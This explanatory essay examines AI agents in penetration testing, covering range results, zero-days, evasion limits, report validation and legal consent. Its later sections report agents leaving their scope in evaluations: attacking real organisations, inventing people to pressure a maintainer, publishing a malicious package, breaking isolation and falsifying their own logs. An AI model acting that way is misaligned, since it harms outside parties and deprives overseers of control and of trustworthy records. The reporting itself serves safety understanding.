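| Short tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

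An agent could solve some of the 86 solved challenges by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic configuration, so they don't represent 86 new weaknesses. The difficulty labels are Irregular's predictions, and both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

But GPT-6 Astra did find several zero-days. One was a memory error in the then-latest version of a widely used open-source database. It let anyone who could reach a vulnerable server over the network run commands on it. Another was in a common browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the programs in web pages. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which normally confines these programs, so a real attacker would have needed another weakness to escape it.

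The third example is closer to the permission flaws that agents often missed in business applications. On an up-to-date phone, the model found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. It reverse-engineered the relevant software and tried its idea on its own test data before touching the target message. The flaw let the app break a permission rule, but that rule was fairly clear from the phone's own list of permissions.

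In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build working attacks from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, so it also tested the model on 20 severe ones in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, that became public between June and August 2026. While working on these, the model found two unreported vulnerabilities and used them in an exploit chain, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The model scored 39.0% on the newer set, according to one outside summary of OpenAI's results. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, but the drop is a reason to discount the perfect score.

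The two companies seem to disagree about well-protected targets. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw were not enough to successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI reports that, in expert-led assessments, the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control.

Both findings could be true, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the experts running OpenAI's assessments may have given the model more help or more time than Irregular did. OpenAI concluded that the model could do such work across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, but Irregular's result is a reason to treat "many" with some caution.

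Agents can therefore find unknown weaknesses, and both companies have been disclosing the ones found in their tests so that they can be fixed. The agents failed most of Irregular's Medium and Hard challenges and all of its Elite ones. Irregular gives no human scores, so we can't conclude from these failures that human specialists would have done better.

### A network with no planted route

On 1 December 2026, the institute published results from Zero Energy, a range that comes closer to testing whether agents can devise new techniques. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted way in. It simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's designers considered likely attacks in advance, and experts reviewed the design's security.

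The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its architecture. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate systems for corporate staff, management and research, each with its own accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated computer for sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines.

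The models started on a computer connected to the network, with no login details and no internet access. The institute gave them the single goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network, and didn't suggest a route. To prove they had succeeded, they had to recover the scrambled password of the built-in administrator account there, which made the result reliable to check.

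GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although the institute says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

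People spent five months building and securing the range's network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Some coverage compared those months with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, but that comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would need. The institute's earlier prediction is a better measure of how surprising the result was. It had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

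Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But every run attacked the same network, so the results don't show how often the model would succeed on a different one.

The result may also help explain why some agents left promising leads too early or never attacked at all. ARTEMIS had instructions to log everything it found, and Lovelace and colleagues' agent had a limit of 60 decisions. The Astra models had a single goal and a much larger budget, and they kept working towards that goal for many hours. They are also stronger models, so the instructions and budget may explain only part of the difference.

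### Whether the technique was new

The institute says both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research", which none of its earlier ranges had produced. It reports that the models formed theories about how a protected service worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography and the internals of operating systems and network protocols.

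A good human researcher does the same when the standard attacks fail, and this counts against van der Baan's argument that agents only find what resembles past weaknesses. The models had learned cryptography and protocols from existing material, as people do, but they still had to work out how to apply that knowledge to a network for which nobody had prepared a solution.

It is weaker evidence that agents can invent techniques new to the whole field. The phrase describes how the models worked, and a model could find by experiment a method that some specialist already uses privately. The zero-days that Irregular describes are also of familiar types, memory errors and a faulty permission check. Agents can now devise an attack for a particular target when no ready-made one works, but it remains uncertain whether they can discover a new class of weakness, as the first person to find an injection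 flaw did.

Few penetration tests require an original attack. A client wants to know how an attacker could get into its network, and an attack that specialists would recognise does as much damage as an original one. Ptacek's point that variations make up most of the job therefore still holds, and agents can now manage much harder variations.

### What Zero Energy left out

The Astra models avoided several difficulties that a real attacker would face. The main one was breaking into the machines that face outwards, which the models could skip because an error in the range's router settings let them reach protected internal services directly. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's description of the result as "a position of assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker already has a foothold. The institute plans to test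 attacks that start with and without a foothold separately in the next version.

Clients often ask penetration testers to start inside the network, as in the university study, to see what an intruder could do from there. The study's result is good evidence about that kind of test, but it doesn't show that the models could have got in from the internet.

The institute also turned off a group of Windows features, including one that makes it harder to steal login details from a machine, because they worked badly in the simulation. Turning them off may have made it easier to move around the network. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so any flaw fixed since then was still open.

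The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. It had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in a working company. Thesis9 notes that a simpler network has fewer ways in but is also easier to search. CISA's testers needed a person to fall for their phishing message, and Zero Energy had no real users to send one to.

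The goal was also much narrower than a client's. The models needed only one route to one account, so an agent could solve Zero Energy 12 times and still leave most of the weaknesses in it unreported.

On the other hand, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models worked without human help. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might each have improved the results. The institute also didn't measure how much the models could add to a human attacker's work, although most testing firms would have people and models work together.

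Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote in the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But according to Help Net Security, he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He had good reason to think so, since many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

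### Going unnoticed

Zero Energy had automatic protective software, but no security team to watch for intruders and respond. Haigh warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable team. Irregular's evasion score supports his caution, since it barely changed while every other score rose except the one for Elite challenges.

Irregular's evasion tasks are short and well defined, so the 52% score is not the chance of evading a real security team. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once and succeeded on every attempt in the other two categories, so the two tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks.

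Evasion is a separate skill because an agent trying to stay hidden can't rely on trial and error, its best way of learning. In most tests, an agent can read the error message after a failed attempt and try something else, and the failure uses only time and tokens. On a monitored network, a failed attempt can raise an alert, and the defenders may then cut the agent off and close whatever access it had opened. If each action had, hypothetically, a 1% chance of alerting somebody, an agent would have only a 13% chance of getting through 200 actions unnoticed. The experiments that helped the Astra models in Zero Energy might have given them away on a real network.

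The agent also has no sure way to check whether it has been detected. A successful break-in produces something it can verify, such as a working password, but a security analyst who spots an intruder may say nothing and keep watching. To stay hidden, the agent has to judge what looks normal in that organisation, such as which administrators work at night and how much data usually leaves the network. A person who has worked in similar organisations may have a feel for this, while an agent has to infer it, often from very little information.

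Human teams often avoid detection by taking their time. CISA's team went unnoticed by the federal organisation's defenders throughout the first phase of its exercise, although the defenders may also have been weak. Another CISA exercise, against an operator of critical infrastructure, lasted about three months, according to the agency's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*. In the published tests, the Astra models have not had to work under pressure to stay undetected.

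Speed may partly make up for poor stealth. The institute says an attacker would need to "avoid or outpace" detection. If an organisation's analysts don't work weekends, an agent that can take over a network in five hours might start on a Friday night and finish before anyone reads the alerts. This would work less well against an organisation whose software isolates suspicious machines within minutes.

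How much an agent's weakness at evasion matters depends on the kind of test the client has bought. In an ordinary penetration test, it matters little because the IT staff often know about the test, as they did at the university. In a red-team exercise, an agent that sets off every alarm would show only that the client's alarms work against a noisy intruder. A threat-led penetration test is harder still, because the agent would have to stay hidden in the way one particular attacker does.

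### The model a tester can actually use

The institute tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse some hacking work) turned off. A tester who buys ordinary access gets a model with the safeguards on. According to Thesis9, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on high-risk cybersecurity help than the version the institute had tested. OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to security professionals it has approved through its Daybreak programme, and it still monitors how they use it.

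The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are small demonstrations that a weakness is real, according to the security vendor MindFort. These exploits are an essential part of a penetration test, so testers whose model refuses to write them have to produce them another way.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test doesn't show how often the model refuses legitimate testers. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review a paused action and continue. When a firm's own software calls the model directly, the task stops, which is a problem for an agent meant to run overnight.

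Honest testers are hard to tell from criminals by their requests alone, because both ask for a way into somebody's system. According to its safety overview, OpenAI can also make the model more cautious with users it considers high-risk. A tester without approved access might well fall into that group just by doing the job properly.

Researchers have already run into this problem, with GPT-6 Astra on AnonVul and with Claude Code on the university network. Anthropic divides its models in a similar way. In June 2026, it limited what the public Claude Fable 5 could do in cybersecurity and gave the stronger Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted defenders and government agencies, according to IBTimes UK's *The Other Half of the AI Boom*.

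A firm may therefore need a human exploit writer even if the best models are better at the work, because the provider won't let the firm use them for that step. The need for a person has little to do with skill or accountability. Large consultancies will probably get approved access more easily than a two-person company will, so the published results are a better guide to what large firms can do.

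This restriction may not last. The institute estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag the strongest models by four to six months. Help Net Security reports that Haigh therefore expects models with abilities like Astra's to become openly available during 2027. Small testing firms and criminals could then use them without a provider's approval. Until that happens, a firm without approved access will probably have to write some of its exploits by hand.

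## Checking what agents report

A working exploit is the best proof that a weakness exists, so a tester whose model refuses to write exploits also loses the easiest way to check what the model reports. Whoever receives a finding has to check whether the weakness is real and whether it matters to this organisation. In the cyber range example, a second agent could confirm that the weakness is real by opening the staff rota again, but only someone at the client could judge whether it matters.

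### The login that failed

During the university test, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with manufacturers' default passwords, but according to Lin and colleagues, the logins had failed. ARTEMIS had relied on the reply "200 OK", which a web server sends when it has handled a request normally. After each wrong password, the site sent ARTEMIS back to the login page, which loaded normally and so returned "200 OK". A person using a browser would have seen the login form again.

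ARTEMIS had a triage module that tried to reproduce each finding. Reproduction doesn't catch mistakes like reading "200 OK" as a successful login, because a second attempt gets the same reply and the agent can misread it again. A better check is to test a case with a known answer, such as a password that must be wrong. If that also produces "200 OK", the reply isn't evidence of a successful login. The agent could also request a page that only logged-in users can see. Newer agents misjudged their own results in similar ways on AnonVul.

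Software can confirm some weaknesses by itself because a successful attack on them has an effect that a failed one can't produce.

| Reported finding | Evidence that software can check | What a person may still have to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent controls a server | It retrieves a secret value that the testers put there beforehand | How much the organisation depends on that server |
| A program mishandles memory | The program crashes under a checking tool | Whether an attacker could ever supply that input |
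| A default password works | The agent opens a page that only logged-in users can see | Whether the account is a deliberate public demonstration |
| One customer can read another's records | The same private record appears in both accounts | Whether the business allows them to share it |
| A server runs an outdated program | The version number | Whether the supplier has already repaired that copy |

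When an agent has gained control of a server, hardly anyone would argue that the access was intended. With the customer records, it is harder to separate whether the agent got access from whether that access is a flaw, because the business may intend it, as with ZeroThreat's auditors.

### What a false alarm costs

Checking takes time whether or not the finding turns out to be real, so the false ones make each real one more expensive:

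hours per true finding = checking time ÷ share of findings that are real

The mixed-model and GPT-5 versions of ARTEMIS each submitted 11 findings, of which nine (82%) and six (55%) respectively were valid. If each check takes an hour, checking either set takes 11 hours, or about 1.2 hours per valid finding for the mixed-model version and 1.8 for the GPT-5 version. The extra 36 minutes or so per valid finding is a nuisance but not a reason to avoid agents.

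The cost rises steeply when few findings are real. At a 5% share, the same hour of checking becomes 20 hours per true finding.

The formula also leaves out volume. Even if all of an agent's findings are real, thousands of them can overwhelm a team. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast sells security software and has an interest in the comparison, but the arithmetic is sound for any tool that reports every possible flaw.

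### What practitioners say about checking

In June 2026, Pentest-Tools.com, which sells security testing tools, surveyed 158 practitioners who used AI in their testing. Of the 147 who had used it to generate findings, 87.8% reported findings that needed significant manual validation (*AI pentesting in 2026*, 2026).

That figure includes 61.2% who said this happened with only 5% to 25% of findings, so for most respondents at least three-quarters of findings needed no such work. Another 26.5% said more than a quarter of findings needed it.

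The company also asked whether teams could handle more than 500 possible weaknesses from a single test. Only 20.3% of respondents had a workflow for that, while 38.6% said it would strain the team and 29.7% called it unmanageable. ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings after ten hours on a network of 8,000 machines, so a team may never face 500 unless its tool does very little filtering. One respondent's tool had produced 300 findings, of which 250 were duplicates, unexploitable or invented. Sorting them took two days, which, assuming eight-hour days, is about three minutes per finding and 19 minutes per real finding. That is little time by the formula, but the respondent had bought the tool to save time and did more manual work than before.

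The firm benefits if testers decide they need better validation tools. Its sample also leaves out anyone who tried AI tools and gave up on them.

TechRadar reported a gloomier survey by Cobalt the same month. The share of organisations relying entirely on AI had fallen from 29% to 9%, and more than three-quarters of respondents had seen AI scanning tools miss critical flaws, according to the headline of *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The survey covered 455 professionals, according to the software security company ReversingLabs (2026).

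The claim became stronger as it was repeated. Cobalt (2026) reports a 20-point fall in full automation "as a preferred approach". People who prefer to combine human work with AI may still trust the AI a good deal, so the result doesn't show that fewer than one in ten trust it. Cobalt also reports that 78% had seen "automated tools" miss real weaknesses, but the headline specifies AI tools.

The two surveys cover opposite errors. Pentest-Tools.com asked mainly about false alarms, which testers discover when they check the results. Cobalt's 78% concerns missed weaknesses, which testers learn about only if something else finds them. Neither survey gives an error rate, because a tester who met the problem once counts the same as one who meets it every day. Both results also serve the interests of the companies that published them.

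### Floods of AI-written reports

The longest public record of checking security reports comes from curl, a free data-transfer program with about thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes counts of the reports that outsiders send him. His team has to ask the same two questions about each report, although these reports aren't penetration tests.

| Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
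| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 477 reports, 2019 to October 2024 | 15.4% | 19.4% | 65.3% |
| 2025 | Below 5% | Not given | Not given |
| 45 findings from Anthropic's scanning service, November 2026 | 11.1% | 80% | 8.9% |

Most reports were wrong even before AI wrote many of them, as the first row shows (Stenberg, 2024, *curl bug-bounty stats*). In 2025, the share of genuine reports fell by at least two-thirds. By July, about 20% of submissions were what Stenberg (2025) calls "AI slop" in *Death by a thousand slops*, meaning reports that a language model had largely made up. He suspected that AI had misled many of the other reporters too. Volunteers needed between 30 minutes and three hours to refute each false report, according to Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles*. Fewer than one report in 20 was genuine, so they spent at least 10 to 60 hours checking reports for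 each vulnerability they confirmed.

Stenberg closed the bounty at the end of January 2026, after it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. He hoped this would remove the incentive to invent reports. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes other projects that banned people who sent bad AI-written reports.

Within a few months, the invented reports had almost disappeared from curl. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that Stenberg mainly credits better tools, and that maintainers of other projects, including Vim and Node.js, noticed the same change. Curl had also stopped paying, so we can't tell from its figures alone which of the two caused the drop, but the change across other projects makes better tools the more likely cause.

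The better reports brought more work. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg says each takes hours or days to assess and better ones take longer, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. He worried about his team's health, and his wife for the first time raised concerns about his hours.

The Linux kernel project had a different problem, duplicate reports. Its private security list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day within two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Most were correct, but researchers running the same tools on the same code kept reporting the same bugs because they couldn't see each other's reports. The project now wants AI-found bugs reported in public, with a verified demonstration. On 1 December,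 Rudra (2026) reported in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that the rules had been rewritten again, so that such bugs get no embargo, the period of secrecy that gives developers time to prepare a fix.

If an agent finds a flaw in widely used software during a penetration test, somebody else's agent can probably find it too, so the client has less time to decide whether to believe the report.

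Bounty programmes have mostly responded by requiring more proof from people who submit reports. Google required people reporting flaws in its open-source software to provide a reproduction or an accepted fix. That wasn't enough, and from 1 October it stopped accepting product vulnerability reports to that programme until at least 2027. Google said the vast majority of the automated submissions were invalid, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026).

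Google's experience seems to contradict Stenberg's, perhaps partly because Google had still been paying bounties. Google and Stenberg may also mean different things by "valid". A bounty programme can reject a real bug because it has no effect on security, and curl now receives a great many reports of such bugs.

HackerOne's submissions rose by 76% in the year to March 2026, and the share describing real vulnerabilities stayed at 25%. The number describing real vulnerabilities therefore also rose by 76%. *AI bug bounty in 2026* (2026), an article on the developer site DEV, misreads these figures when it concludes that the increase was "almost entirely noise". Reviewers still had to check four submissions on average to find each real vulnerability, and they had 76% more submissions to check.

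### Real, but not important

In November 2026, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 findings that it classed as vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of them described real problems, but his team considered only five of those to be vulnerabilities and the other 36 to be ordinary bugs. Of the remaining four findings, three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, since its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

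If each check takes an hour, people spend 1.1 hours checking for each real defect they confirm and nine hours for each vulnerability. The scan's success rate is 91% if every real defect counts and 11% if only vulnerabilities do, so a company selling the scan could accurately quote a much higher rate than a sceptic would.

Curl is an unusual target. Developers have examined it closely for decades, so few serious flaws should remain, and the team had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Stenberg's main explanation is that AI tends to find theoretical problems that no user has ever run into.

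Severity ratings were better on a broader set of software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview. Six independent security firms checked nearly all of a set of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating, so the model had overrated about three in ten of the real ones. Anthropic sells the model, and the checked findings may not be typical of the 6,202 it had rated that highly. Still, the 90.6% is evidence against a prediction by Cobalt's security chief, Andrew Obadiaru, who told Infosecurity Magazine that unguided tools of this class would produce even more false positives than today's scanners.

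Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that human reporters, like AI agents, are bad at telling vulnerabilities from other bugs. His team does better because it knows how people use curl and which inputs an attacker could control. A penetration tester is also an outsider, so the client's own staff may be more useful than a better tester for judging whether a bug is a vulnerability.

A client can write some of this down before the test, for example by listing the systems whose failure would stop the business and the defences around each one. An agent could then use the list to adjust its severity ratings. But many organisations don't know that an important process depends on a forgotten server, and the agent's ratings would be wrong wherever the list is.

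Curl also lets people dispute severity. Stenberg explains that each report starts with a label showing that the team is still assessing it, and that anyone with a convincing argument can ask for a different verdict later. A testing firm could similarly give the reason for each rating, so that the client can challenge the reason as well as the number.

### Validators that report only working attacks

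Companies that sell agents can answer complaints about false alarms well with an automatic validator, which tries each suspected attack and passes on only those that demonstrably work. XBOW's checking agent and ARTEMIS's triage module are examples. HackerOne has added "agentic validation capabilities" to help its customers with AI-generated reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

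A validator nearly eliminates false alarms when it uses a fixed oracle, such as a planted secret, but a language model that validates by reading the agent's evidence can repeat the agent's mistake. In May, a scan of curl with Mythos Preview reported five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg, curl's lead developer, was amused by the word "confirmed" because the AI had confirmed the findings itself. His team accepted one of the five and rated it low severity.

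A validator can also throw away real weaknesses. Suppose an agent reports 100 findings, of which 55 are real, and its validator passes 80% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. These rates are invented for illustration. The client then receives 44 real findings and nine false ones. The valid share rises from 55% to 83%, and if each finding takes an hour to check, the checking time per real finding falls from 1.8 hours to 1.2, but the client never hears about the other 11 real weaknesses.

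Those 11 are unlikely to be a random sample. Some will be flaws that the validator couldn't safely demonstrate on a live system, such as one that would crash it, and others will be permission flaws where a successful exploit gives no clear sign. The validator may also reject real findings if its underlying model refuses to write exploits.

Weaknesses the agent missed are a larger gap, because a validator can only remove items from the list. On 12 June, about a month after discussing the Mythos scan, Stenberg wrote in his weekly email that curl had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. The October release fixed another 22, one of them "rather significant". Some of these may have entered the code after the scan, but its short, accurate report was still a poor guide to how much was left to find.

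Validators also don't establish whether a finding matters. All 45 of the November findings came with reproducers, but the maintainers judged that 40 of them weren't vulnerabilities. A reproducer proves that the software behaves as the report describes, but not that the behaviour harms anyone.

There is little independent evidence on validators. Lin and colleagues had findings checked after ARTEMIS's triage module filtered them, but they built the module themselves. Both versions of ARTEMIS used it, and 82% and 55% of their findings were valid, so a validator doesn't guarantee a reliable report. The outside firms that checked Mythos Preview's findings measured false alarms and severity, but not what the model had missed. The verdicts on curl findings come from curl's own developers, some of whom sell support for it, and cover only that one unusual program.

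Nobody appears to have published an independent test that gives a commercial validator known real and false findings and counts both kinds of error. A client can get a rough idea of how often a validator rejects real findings by asking for the rejected ones and having a tester check a few. In the invented example, the validator rejected 47 findings, 11 of them real. A tester who checked ten of the 47 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the real ones.

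## Permission and responsibility on live systems

A tester can check an agent's findings after the test, when a mistake mostly wastes time, but a mistake about permission affects somebody's working system and may be impossible to undo. On the authority view, testing will always need people because a test is lawful only within the client's consent, it can cause damage, and someone has to be accountable for it. All three premises are true, but they may require less human work than the view suggests.

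### Whose consent, and for what

Permission legally separates a penetration tester from a criminal. Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, it is an offence to make a computer perform a function in order to gain access that you know is unauthorised. Access is authorised if somebody entitled to control it has consented.

The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the 2024 guide to Britain's scheme for threat-led penetration tests of financial firms, applies this rule. Before testing starts, the firm has to confirm to its regulator that contracts are in place. The testing company has to make sure it has permission to test the systems in scope, to avoid breaching the Act. A bank can't consent to an attack on a supplier's servers, so it should involve suppliers early if they own important systems.

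Much like human testers, agents choose their techniques as they go, and clients already consent to broad types of attack instead of individual steps. But a human tester who strays onto a stranger's server usually knows it, and the offence depends on that knowledge. If an agent does the same while its operator is asleep, there may be nobody who knew. The stranger could still sue for any damage. The legal uncertainty that Hanstock describes therefore affects both the operator, who can't be sure of being protected, and the victim, who can't be sure that anyone committed a crime.

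Consent to a penetration test requires someone with authority over the systems to define the scope precisely and to decide again whenever the scope changes, but nobody has to watch the agent for the consent to hold.

### What financial regulators ask of testers

CBEST tests run on the firm's live systems unless there is a legal or ethical reason against it, so they risk causing damage. A small group of senior staff at the firm, called the control group, manages that risk and can halt the test at any time. The testing company must be accredited, and certified individuals must sign off all its major activities and reports. Their certificates cover managing risk to live systems as well as technical skill.

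The guide also makes the testing company responsible for carrying out the attack, but holds an executive at the tested firm accountable for it. That executive may know nothing about hacking, and the certified testers provide the technical judgement. The tested firm must alert the regulator if it suspects that underqualified staff are doing important work.

An agent working without a certified person would not meet these rules. However, a "major activity" could reasonably mean a whole attack scenario, which an agent might complete in hundreds of steps between signatures. The testers usually report progress to the control group only once a week.

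The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, has similar requirements. Financial firms that the authorities select must have a threat-led test on their live systems at least every three years. Under Article 27, testers must be highly reputable, have specific expertise in this kind of testing, and either hold certification or follow a formal code of conduct. They also need insurance that covers misconduct and negligence, which a company that runs agents can take out but an agent can't. The rules are much clearer about who is liable than about how much of the work a person has to do.

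CREST's disciplinary process is another way to hold a company to account. It also covers companies accredited for their use of AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*.

### How people supervised ARTEMIS

Lin and colleagues closely supervised the agents they tested on a university's live network. The university's vulnerability disclosure policy legally protected testers who followed its rules. Lin and colleagues also defined the limits on the agents' activity in advance. Agents were out of scope if they touched anything outside the listed parts of the network, including suppliers' or cloud companies' systems. Unsafe activity included causing outages, locking accounts, permanently deleting data and trying to deceive people.

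A member of the research team watched each session live and could end it immediately. These watchers were computer science students with experience in networking and security, and the university's IT department had trained them. A member of the IT staff also monitored the network for problems. The team could stop an agent in three independent ways: ending its program, shutting down the machine it ran on, or cutting that machine's network connection.

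The watchers saw no out-of-scope or unsafe activity. This is encouraging, but only five agent runs produced any findings. If agents left their scope in one run out of 12, there would be about a 65% chance that all five runs would stay within it. The watchers never had to step in, so the study also doesn't show how well they would have caught a problem.

One-to-one supervision costs more than running the agent. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $291 in model fees for 16 hours. Having someone watch it for that long would cost $960 at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues use for a professional tester. Students would probably cost less, but the $960 leaves out the IT staff. A client who wanted this level of supervision would lose much of the saving from using an agent.

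### Agents that left their scope

In 2026, agents run by several organisations attacked real systems without permission. The best-documented cases happened while the organisations were testing how well models could hack.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

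AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the activity had started. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, which came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up live monitoring of the exercise. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

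Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) added a fourth. The four cases involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. None of the instructions said which systems were in scope.

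The models differed in how they responded to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was in scope because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the session with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.
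- An internal research model stopped once it realised its target was real. This may have been luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the session.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In re-runs, stronger hints that the setting was real made little difference, and the model stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
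- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In three of the four cases, there is no sign that anything stopped the agent while it was working. Anthropic found the incidents by searching its records afterwards. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the Opus 4.6 case, which dated from January. A later search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

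In the largest incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the exercise was scored. The activity died down as the agents' runs ended. METR doesn't know why so many ended at about the same time, so its account does not show whether anyone intervened. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

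METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in about 7% of the sessions it evaluated. To answer Hanstock's question about whose authority an agent acted under, a client needs a record that the agent can't change. The testing company therefore needs to keep its log somewhere the agent can't reach.

### How different a client's test would be

The conditions in these exercises were unusual, and a commercial test would probably look more like the university study.

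| Condition | ARTEMIS at the university | AISI's exercise | Anthropic's exercises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated limits | A list of permitted networks | No instruction against deceiving people | No stated scope |
| Internet access | Available | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
| Cyber safeguards | Those of public models | Off | Off |
| Supervision | A researcher in every session and IT staff on the network | General security monitoring | Review of records afterwards |

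Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This offers little reassurance to testing firms, because a penetration test involves giving Claude that instruction. Firms with approved access may also use versions of the models with looser safeguards.

Many of the OpenAI agents in the incidents had tasks that were impossible to complete, and the same could easily happen in a commercial test. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe there was no solution within the intended limits, and AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. A client that has fixed its weaknesses may set such a task by accident, because if the agent's only goal is to get in, the remaining ways in may all be out of scope. Asking the agent to report everything it tried is probably safer,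 because it can then finish the job without breaking in.

Stating the scope helps but isn't enough. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The models did so only after writing that the setting was simulated, which was true, so these rates may not carry over to real systems. Even so, a client should not rely on an agent to stay within a written limit that prevents it from finishing the task.

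Penetration testing also exposes agents to manipulation by the systems they attack. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026) argue in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* that most existing safeguards were designed for chatbots, which produce only text, under human supervision. A testing agent turns what it reads into commands, so someone who manipulated it could direct its attacks at an unauthorised target.

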